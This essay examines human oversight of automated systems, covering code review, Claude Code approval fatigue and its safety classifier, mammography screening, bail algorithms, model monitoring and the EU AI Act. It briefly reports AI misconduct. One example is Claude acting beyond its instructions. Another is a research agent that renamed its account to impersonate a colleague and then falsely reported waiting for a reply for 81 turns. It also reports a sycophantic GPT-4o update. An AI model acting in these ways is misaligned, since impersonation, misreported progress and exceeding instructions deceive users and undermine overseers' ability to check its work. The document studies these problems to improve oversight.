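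### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests at the company that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. One might expect it to rise if review had become much worse. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-labelled code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

That conclusion is reasonable for faults that break something quickly, because engineers tend to notice and undo them. For other faults, the revert rate depends on detection:

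revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those faults that someone finds and undoes

The revert rate is 2% if 4% of changes are faulty and engineers undo half of them, but also if 6% are faulty and they undo a third. Since people were examining a smaller share of the code, detection could realistically have fallen. A security hole might go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it. He and his colleagues accept that reverts don't capture all defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

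Even when the failure rate is constant, the number of failures can grow, and customers experience the number rather than the rate. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times.

The merge rate is even less informative about quality, because a lenient reviewer merges more. It fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have stopped more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more experiments now that code took little effort to produce.

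Reverts would also have stayed flat if the lost human reviews had never caught much, or if the automated reviewers caught the same faults. In either case, removing the human reviews would have done little harm. To find out, the company could have experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes that skipped human review, and count the serious faults they find. The result comes from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so it might not hold elsewhere.

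### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents that write code also run commands, some of which can delete files or send data to other people. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each such command, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

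A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If only 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Measuring how many dangerous commands reviewers catch requires a set of commands already known to be safe or dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier model blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same 1,053 commands.

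The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but about 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed.

The experiment probably makes people look worse than they are in ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing they approved could do damage. Testers who click quickly also get through more requests, so the figure for later requests may partly reflect which testers reached 50 requests rather than fatigue. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was about to make the classifier the default. Even so, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

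The same users are more demanding when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, and reject 39% of these plans. Some of these rejections presumably reflect taste rather than errors. But users review plans less often than commands, and can judge a plan against what they want. Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may use their attention better than asking about every step, though a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

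Many people also turn off the check themselves. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. An approval step that interrupts people too often can therefore lead them to turn it off.

In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed about nine (17%). Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

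The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop after weeks of false alarms.

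Brandwine offered an analogy and his own experience but no measurements. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers will run fewer agents if a person has to approve every action. The claim could still be true, and the decline among Anthropic's testers supports it, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from that conclusion.

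Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which the person who deployed an agent remains responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. This may make people more careful about what they let an agent do, as the experiment on accountability suggests. But holding someone responsible after an outage does not prevent the command that caused it, so Amazon also limits each agent's permissions and prohibits some destructive actions.

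Amazon has also kept human checks. After the December disruption at its cloud division, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The two positions are compatible if such access is rare enough for a colleague to consider each request properly.

### Whether weak oversight is better than none

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they fail in two ways. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them, and the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the algorithm does harm, the agency can blame that official, who may have had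 little chance of preventing it.

One reply is that imperfect review still stops some errors. If the benefits office makes 5,000 wrong decisions a year and a tired caseworker catches only 10% of them, 500 people keep their payments. In Michigan, reviewers who contacted claimants learned new facts that led to the reversal of about a thousand findings staff had earlier approved.

Whether this answers Green's objection depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. If the office would use the same model anyway, removing the caseworker would harm 500 more people. If the office could only get approval for the model by promising human review, that promise allowed 4,500 errors, which should be compared with the errors caseworkers made before the model was used. Green's objection is strongest when approval of a controversial system depends on the promise of a human check, and weaker when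 the system is already in use and the only proposal is to drop the checker.

Green does not propose removing people either. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. Ji (2026) adds in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight focuses on the official and neglects whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Careful checking by a caseworker would not by itself enable a claimant to do either.

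Collecting the evidence Green asks for need not be expensive. The benefits office could slip 50 claims with known errors into its caseworkers' normal work, without telling them which ones, and stop any wrong suspension before it took effect. Fifty claims would be too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but easily enough to distinguish a team that finds 60% of the errors from one that finds 10%.

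## Where automation caught more errors or treated people more evenly

Automation can remove much of the human checking without letting more errors through. In the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, Swedish radiologists who worked with an AI system did 44% less reading and found more cancers. Human experts miss a lot and disagree with each other, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to improve on them.

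### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because one often misses a cancer that the other sees. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists for this, and even two readers miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, 20% to 30% of interval cancers turn out to have looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

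Nearly all women who attend screening are healthy, so most second readings find nothing. The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether an AI system could identify the scans that most needed a second reader. Software randomly assigned each woman's scan to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

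For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after reading the scan without the marks. Radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for more tests, though they had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

Among the first 80,020 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings and the other group 83,231. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results for all 105,915 women. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

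| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers, its main measure. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, narrowly excluded such a rise. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). ecancer reported a 12% reduction without mentioning this.

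The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

In the first 80,020 women, radiologists in the AI group found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. Lång and colleagues note that low-grade in situ cancers may never progress. But Gommers and colleagues found that the share caught at screening rose for invasive cancers and not for in situ ones.

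The trial saved work by directing radiologists' attention to the scans where it was most useful. Two radiologists read each of the 7% of the AI group's first 39,996 scans that scored 10, and these scans contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000 scans, so a second reader would have had very little left to find.

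The trial did not test removing the remaining reader. Radiologists also used information that was not in the images. Of the 440 women they recalled after a single reading, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump.

Other evidence suggests that an AI system might need even less human help. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared different ways of reading the same scans. One radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (1.04 times as many), and so did AI alone (0.98 times). But radiologists still read the scans in the trial, so they could find cancers that the AI missed.

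Lång and colleagues were counting on some automation bias when they let radiologists see the risk score. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to miss a cancer. The rate of false alarms stayed the same, so the scores did no obvious harm. But Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists might come to rely on the system too much once studies had shown it to be safe.

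Less experienced radiologists might also do worse. The 16 who took part all worked at one unit, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions.

### How much experts differ

Radiologists can disagree about the same image. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined 257,671 mammograms from Danish screening. The first radiologist to read each one caught 63.7% of the cancers, while two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, caught 73.9%. So in at least 10% of the women with cancer, the first radiologist cleared a scan that the second found suspicious. The true rate of disagreement must be higher, because this figure leaves out the cancers that only the first radiologist noticed.

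Judges also differ, although the evidence compares similar groups of defendants, not identical cases. In New York City, chance largely determines which judge decides whether a defendant is released or jailed before trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) report in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. For about one defendant in four, the outcome would depend on which group the judge came from.

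The same judge can also be inconsistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

A fixed model gives the same score to any two people with the same record, whichever courtroom they are in. This makes treatment more even, but not necessarily more accurate. The model also makes the same mistakes in every courtroom, so a person it misjudges in one would be misjudged in all of them, as in systemic rejection. Michigan's MiDAS program was consistent in applying the same faulty rule to everyone.

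### Bail decisions in simulation and in practice

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could improve on judges comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on past bail cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk New York law requires judges to consider. Comparing the model's choices with the judges' was difficult because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

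The records can't fill this gap. Suppose two defendants have the same recorded details, but the judge released one and jailed the other. The judge may have noticed something in court that the records leave out, so the released defendant's behaviour is a poor guide to what the jailed one would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

To get around this problem, the researchers used differences in leniency between judges. Suppose cases are assigned at random, so that two judges see similar groups of defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 of 100, and 18 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 of them fail to appear. The algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If six of those ten had failed to appear, that leaves 12 failures among the remaining 80, compared with 14 among the strict judge's 80.

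The algorithm does better here at the same jailing rate. The comparison uses only defendants whose behaviour is known, so it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail.

In simulations, the algorithm could have reduced the jail population by 40% with no increase in crime, while also reducing the disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic people in jail, according to Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI*. A judge might care about more than court appearances, so the researchers also checked re-arrests and violent crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who were part of the team, report that the algorithm did better than judges on both.

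Courts that introduced risk tools saw much less improvement. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the record disappointing. In some places, decisions returned to their old pattern within a few years, and in others the tools did not meet goals such as reducing detention. Some tools were also no more accurate than people. In an experiment described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people recruited online predicted reoffending correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool.

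This record doesn't refute the simulation, because many of the tools were simpler than the simulated model, and COMPAS does not appear to use machine learning. Ludwig and Mullainathan mainly blame the tools' poor construction. They helped build a tool for New York, so they have some interest in that explanation. But in the simulation, courts also followed the algorithm's recommendations, whereas real judges could ignore them.

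More recent evidence shows that recommendations can change judges' decisions for reasons other than accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 50% more common. One explanation is that judges could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a violent crime, so they worried less about their reputations. A simulation based only on the algorithm's predictions would miss this effect, which could make decisions better or worse.

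### Whether models are easier to correct than people

Ludwig and Mullainathan also argue that an algorithm's faults are easier to diagnose and fix than those of human psychology, provided that regulation is good. This argument from auditability depends on several premises:

1. The organisation records the model's inputs and outputs and keeps each version of the model.
2. Someone can rerun the model on altered inputs to find out what affects its decisions.
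3. Someone can compare its outputs with what turned out to be true.
4. A change to the model corrects all its later decisions at once.

One advantage of a model over a person is that it can be rerun on the same cases. The benefits office could take 1,000 old claims, change only the date each claimant last moved, rerun the model, and count how many flags change. A caseworker who judged the same claims twice might remember them or guess the purpose of the test. The MASAI team is storing its mammograms so that researchers can run updated versions of the AI system on them and compare the results with the known outcomes.

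But the people with the most reason to examine a model often have no access to it. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that many criminal justice algorithms are secret, which prevents defendants from challenging them. The audit of the care-management algorithm depended on access that outside researchers rarely get.

Researchers with access to the fraud model can show by rerunning it that it penalises people who have moved, but they need data on outcomes to tell whether those people committed fraud. Errors are easier to detect in cancer screening, because a missed cancer that grows will usually lead to a diagnosis that appears in a cancer registry. There is no similar record of defendants who were wrongly jailed or of frauds that went undetected.

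Someone also has to look for the errors. Testing MiDAS on a few claimants with uneven earnings could have exposed the problem with averaging well before Michigan's agency stopped its automatic fraud findings. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that regulation gives those who build and buy algorithms little incentive to find such problems, and that no safeguard prevents the use of badly built tools.

Correcting a model can be much quicker than retraining hundreds of people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The data differed from what the researchers had tested the system on, so they had to adjust its thresholds. Because the system's results did not influence patients' care during the trial, the researchers found the problem before it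 affected any patients.

However, a bad change spreads as quickly as a good one. For example, Anthropic's repair to its servers exposed another fault. Fixing a model also doesn't undo its past decisions, so Michigan's agency still had to re-examine tens of thousands of old fraud findings.

### What made the screening trial different

The clearest difference between MASAI and the cases in which automation hid errors is good measurement. The researchers followed women for two years and could compare the results with those of a randomly chosen group who received ordinary double reading. Without that group, the count of 82 interval cancers would have been hard to interpret. Michigan's agency did not learn how often its program had been wrong until it reviewed old cases.

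MASAI also kept at least one radiologist for every scan, whereas MiDAS made most of the findings in Michigan's review without staff involvement. Judges still made the decisions when courts used bail tools, but this was not enough for the tools to succeed. Courts could observe only the outcomes of the people they released, and few had a proper comparison group.

Lång and colleagues also decided in advance that the trial could end early if the AI group's cancer detection rate fell to three per 1,000 women, compared with about five in ordinary screening. They checked the rate after about 80,000 women had joined. Throughout the trial, they monitored the number of women whom radiologists recalled, since a drop could mean missed cancers. A limit set in advance is harder to explain away than a warning that arrives after officials have committed to a scheme. The Australian government could have stopped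 Robodebt at any time, but it kept using averaging for almost three years after the scheme's faults were apparent.

One trial with all these features can't show which of them are essential. Some would disappear if clinics adopted AI-supported reading for everyone, leaving no comparison group. A screening programme could keep one by still sending a random share of women to ordinary double reading. But MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, so a small comparison group would reveal only a much larger rise.

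## How failures are detected once people no longer check each decision

A caseworker who reads every claim may notice errors while deciding them, but an office that automates the decisions has to look for errors separately. The Swedish screening trial did this with a randomly chosen comparison group and two years of follow-up, which few organisations can do for every system they run. Most use less demanding methods, each of which misses some kinds of failure.

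### Trying out a new model

In a shadow run, a new model receives the same live cases as the old one, but only the old model's outputs take effect. Engineers record and compare both sets of outputs. The trial run of Google's mammography system in Britain worked similarly, so the badly set thresholds affected no patients.

A shadow run also reduces the number of cases experts have to examine. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their error rates comes from the cases where they disagree. Suppose the benefits office runs a new fraud model on 10,000 claims and it disagrees with the old one on 300. Caseworkers investigate those 300 and find that the new model was right on 180 and the old one on 120. The new model therefore made 60 fewer errors on the 10,000 claims. But the office has learned nothing about the errors both models make, and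 there may be many if both learned from the same records.

A staged release can reveal how people respond to a new model's outputs, which a shadow run can't do because nobody acts on them. The organisation gives the new version to a small share of users or cases, and widens its use only if measurements stay good. Software can compare the two groups and automatically return everyone to the old version if errors or delays pass a limit engineers set in advance. If a fault makes the new model wrongly suspend 5% of claimants, a release covering 5% of the office's 400 daily claims causes one wrong suspension a day instead of 20.

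Automatic rollback works well for crashes, which appear in the measurements within minutes. A wrongful suspension may not appear until the claimant appeals, and by then the new version may be handling every claim. The limit that triggers a rollback also has to be set on a measurement that reflects the failure. OpenAI first tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small share of users, but they seemed to like it, so their reactions did not expose the problem.

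### Alarms on inputs and outputs

Once a model is in full use, the cheapest way to detect failures is to monitor statistics that don't require knowing the right answers. Engineers pick a reference period and record, for example, how often each input is missing and what share of cases the model flags. Software recalculates these figures every hour or day and sends an alert if one has moved too far from its reference value. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that teams use such changes as a stand-in for accuracy because the true outcomes are often unavailable while the model is running.

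In six of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, teams tracked the distribution of the model's predictions as a general warning sign. One team expected about 5% of predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as clear evidence that the model or the population had changed. A practitioner in another group noticed that a model was making far fewer predictions than usual, and found that one of its inputs had been arriving empty. But at one company, a filter that wrongly removed a quarter of the data went unnoticed for a few months.

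The benefits model normally flags about 27 claims a day, with a standard deviation of about five. An alarm set at 42 flags a day would rarely go off by chance and would quickly catch a broken address feed that doubled the number of flags. It would not catch the errors caused by a new law that made a previously suspicious pattern of earnings legal. Claimants would fill in their forms as before and the model would flag as many claims, but more of the flags would be wrong. This is concept shift, which monitoring researchers call concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources, and found only two that monitored concept drift.

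More alarms also mean more false alarms. If an office tests 40 inputs every day at the 5% significance level, it will get an average of two false alarms a day when nothing has changed. One team that spoke to Leest and colleagues reduced the number by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as missing values in an input and a shift in the predictions. However, this method misses faults that affect only one signal.

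An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. The same team once spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in incoming data. The company had a record of the change, but nothing connected that record to the alarm.

### How many labelled cases it takes to notice a change

To measure an error rate, someone has to find out the right answers. The benefits office could draw a random sample of decisions, ask experienced caseworkers to investigate the claims without seeing the model's output, and count the errors. Hiding the output guards against automation bias. The main difficulty is that this requires many cases.

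Suppose the model's error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the office compares a sample from before the rise with one from after it. It wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual formula for the size of each sample is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.015, this gives about 7,700 cases in each period. The office should then find about 77 errors in the first sample and 116 in the second, a difference of 39. Chance alone gives this difference a standard deviation of about 14, so the expected rise is 2.8 standard deviations. A rise must reach 1.96 standard deviations to be significant, and because the expected rise is 0.84 above that threshold, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it.

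Larger rises are much easier to detect:

| Error rate rises from 1% to | Labelled cases needed in each period | Working days at 50 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 154 |
| 2% | 2,300 | 46 |
| 3% | 770 | 15 |

Collecting the second sample in the first row takes 154 days, and in that time the higher error rate causes about 300 extra wrong decisions. If the office already knows the old rate precisely from years of records, it needs only about 3,500 new cases.

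The same arithmetic limits staged releases. To detect this rise in a version that handles 5% of claims, the office would need between 4,000 and 5,000 labelled cases from that version. If the version handled 20 claims a day, collecting them would take most of a year. At a national agency with 40,000 claims a day, the version would handle 2,000 a day and reach that number in two or three days, but the agency would need to establish the right answer for every one of those claims.

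A small rise in the overall error rate can hide a large rise in one group. If self-employed people make 5% of claims and their error rate jumps from 1% to 11%, the overall rate rises to 1.5%. A sample of roughly 100 self-employed claimants' cases in each period would probably reveal the jump, but the office would have to know which group to check. In four of the seven focus groups, teams already broke down their statistics by segments such as country or type of customer.

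The right answers may also arrive late. If a fraud investigation takes six months, the office can't detect a rise until at least six months after it starts, however many claims it investigates. Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome, so two of the teams in the focus groups made predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them, to see what happened. Two other teams could not do this because of regulation or the risk to the business.

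People may also disagree about what counts as an error. Some data scientists told Leest and colleagues that they judged a model by whether its predictions matched the true frequencies in the population. Their business colleagues cared more about whether it triggered the number of actions they wanted.

### Complaints

Teams receive complaints without having to sample decisions, and the complaints mostly concern errors that have hurt someone. Many teams depend on them. One practitioner, whose colleagues report any output that looks wrong, told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." In five of the study's seven focus groups, teams relied on people's judgement in this way without having written down what a correct output would be.

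Complaints depend on people recognising an error and expecting a response. Programmers noticed that Claude Code had got worse before Anthropic explained why, while appeals caught at most about a tenth of Michigan's overturned fraud findings. An office that wants to detect faults this way also has to group complaints by cause, because complaints about the same fault can look like isolated mistakes when different clerks handle them.

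### How well organisations monitor their models

There is little public evidence that monitoring tools work. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Nine of these evaluated the approach or tool in live production, 24 tested it on stored data or in controlled conditions, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. Some vendors instead cited the number of teams using their product, which reflects sales and doesn't show whether the product catches failures.

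The count partly reflects which sources the researchers included. Of the 45 unevaluated sources, 42 came from outside the academic literature, and most of those were vendors' websites, where one wouldn't expect to find a research study. Vendors may have run unpublished tests, but buyers can't rely on those. The gap was particularly wide for generative AI.

No source covered the whole system, from the incoming data to the effects on the people who use it. Software did most of the detecting and alerting, while people still chose what to measure and investigated the causes. The evaluations mostly measured whether a monitor found known problems or ran quickly, and rarely whether it improved results for the organisation. Monitoring therefore moves human work from individual decisions to configuring and investigating alarms, and an office that dismisses its caseworkers may have no one left who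 can do this.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 77% said they monitored their systems in use. About three-quarters of those who monitored had run into problems, compared with a little under half of those who didn't. Teams may start monitoring because they have had trouble, but some teams that don't monitor probably have problems they don't know about.

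About 40% of the respondents needed at least three days, and sometimes more than a week, to find and fix a problem. At 20 wrong suspensions a day, an error that lasted five working days would affect 100 people. Like post-mortems, the survey leaves out problems that nobody found, so the typical delay is probably longer. The respondents also complained of fatigue from repeated false alarms.

The sample is a weak basis for estimating how common monitoring is. The researchers recruited 63 people through social media and direct messages and 28 through a paid survey platform, and 35% of all participants lived in Pakistan. They cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in use were not monitored at all.

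### Agents that work through many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of actions to complete one task, so the organisation also has to decide how many the agent may take before a person checks its work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. This suggests that most organisations had not yet let agents run for long without a human check. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the limit may have risen.

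A limit on the number of steps helps only if the person who intervenes can see what has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing crashed, and each progress report looked reasonable on its own.

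The researchers then examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run, or around the sixth step of 33. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person who checked the run at step ten would often have had time to prevent the failure, if they read that evidence instead of the agent's own summary.

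These figures don't show how often agents notice their mistakes, because the sample contains only failures and would exclude runs in which an agent caught an error and recovered. The runs came from public test collections rather than companies' live systems, and a language model labelled them. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had also labelled, the model placed the first error earlier than the step they considered decisive, possibly because its task was different.

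### What incident collections can show

Incident reports could show how failures are usually detected, but existing collections depend heavily on which failures people wrote down. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, but picked the cases by hand, so the figure is not an estimate for AI systems in general. The paper also counts the British Post Office's Horizon system as an AI failure, although Horizon was ordinary accounting software.

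Two other details make the figure even less reliable. The abstract describes all 50 incidents in the full collection as real, but the text describes some as composites. One category, failures of the evaluation itself, is silent by definition, so including it raises the share.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components and found that 51% were silent. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a company's software searched its documents by converting them into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and comparing these with the embedding of the user's question. A scheduled job began using a new model to convert the documents, but the software still used the old model for questions. The search kept returning documents, most likely irrelevant ones,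 and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

The 51% and 53% figures measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence and neither confirms the other. Bajaj calls a failure silent if people discover it only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. A failure found after 4.2 days would count as delayed instead.

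Paul and Nandy took 97 of their incidents from open-source projects and the other 53 from a few organisations. They included an incident only if someone had documented its cause and it had either visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. These rules exclude failures that nobody noticed, so 4.2 days is probably an underestimate too.

Automatic checks between components, such as one that measures whether the retrieved documents resemble the question, caught 73% of silent failures in a test system. However, the researchers had planted the faults themselves, and a team that knows which faults to expect can design better checks for them.

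Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Monitoring software detected about 74% of them, and people or customers had to find the rest. This detection rate looks much better than in the other two collections, but in most of the incidents the service failed to answer at all. Users received a general server error, which software can easily count, in about 74% of incidents. The study shows that automatic detection works fairly well for failures that produce an error, but it gives little evidence about how often the service returned wrong answers.

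### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this monitoring compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities decide whether to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the fraud model would probably qualify.

Article 14 requires a provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system's operation and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

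Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

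The rules for most high-risk uses, including benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The Act best addresses the problem of overseers who lack authority. A clerk who can see a flagged claim but can't release the payment would not meet its standard. But the Act does not require anyone to measure what share of errors overseers catch, and knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. A benefits office could train its caseworkers and give them full authority to overrule the model, yet never discover that they miss nine errors in ten.

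The monitoring duty has a similar gap. The Act sets no minimum sample of correctly labelled cases and no maximum detection delay, so a provider could write a plan that relies on input and output statistics and misses concept drift. Providers also often need users' records to learn whether decisions were right. Under the Act, users are supposed to pass on relevant information, but they can't pass on outcomes they never recorded, such as missed frauds.

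Incident reporting helps least with silent failures, because the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The requirement also covers only serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but lawyers could argue for a long time over whether several hundred wrongful suspensions qualify. Reporting could still help other offices that use the same model, if the authorities share what they learn.

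The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. Such explanations could make complaints more useful for detecting errors; Robodebt's notices never explained how the department had calculated a debt. But the Act probably wouldn't cover a European version of Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people.
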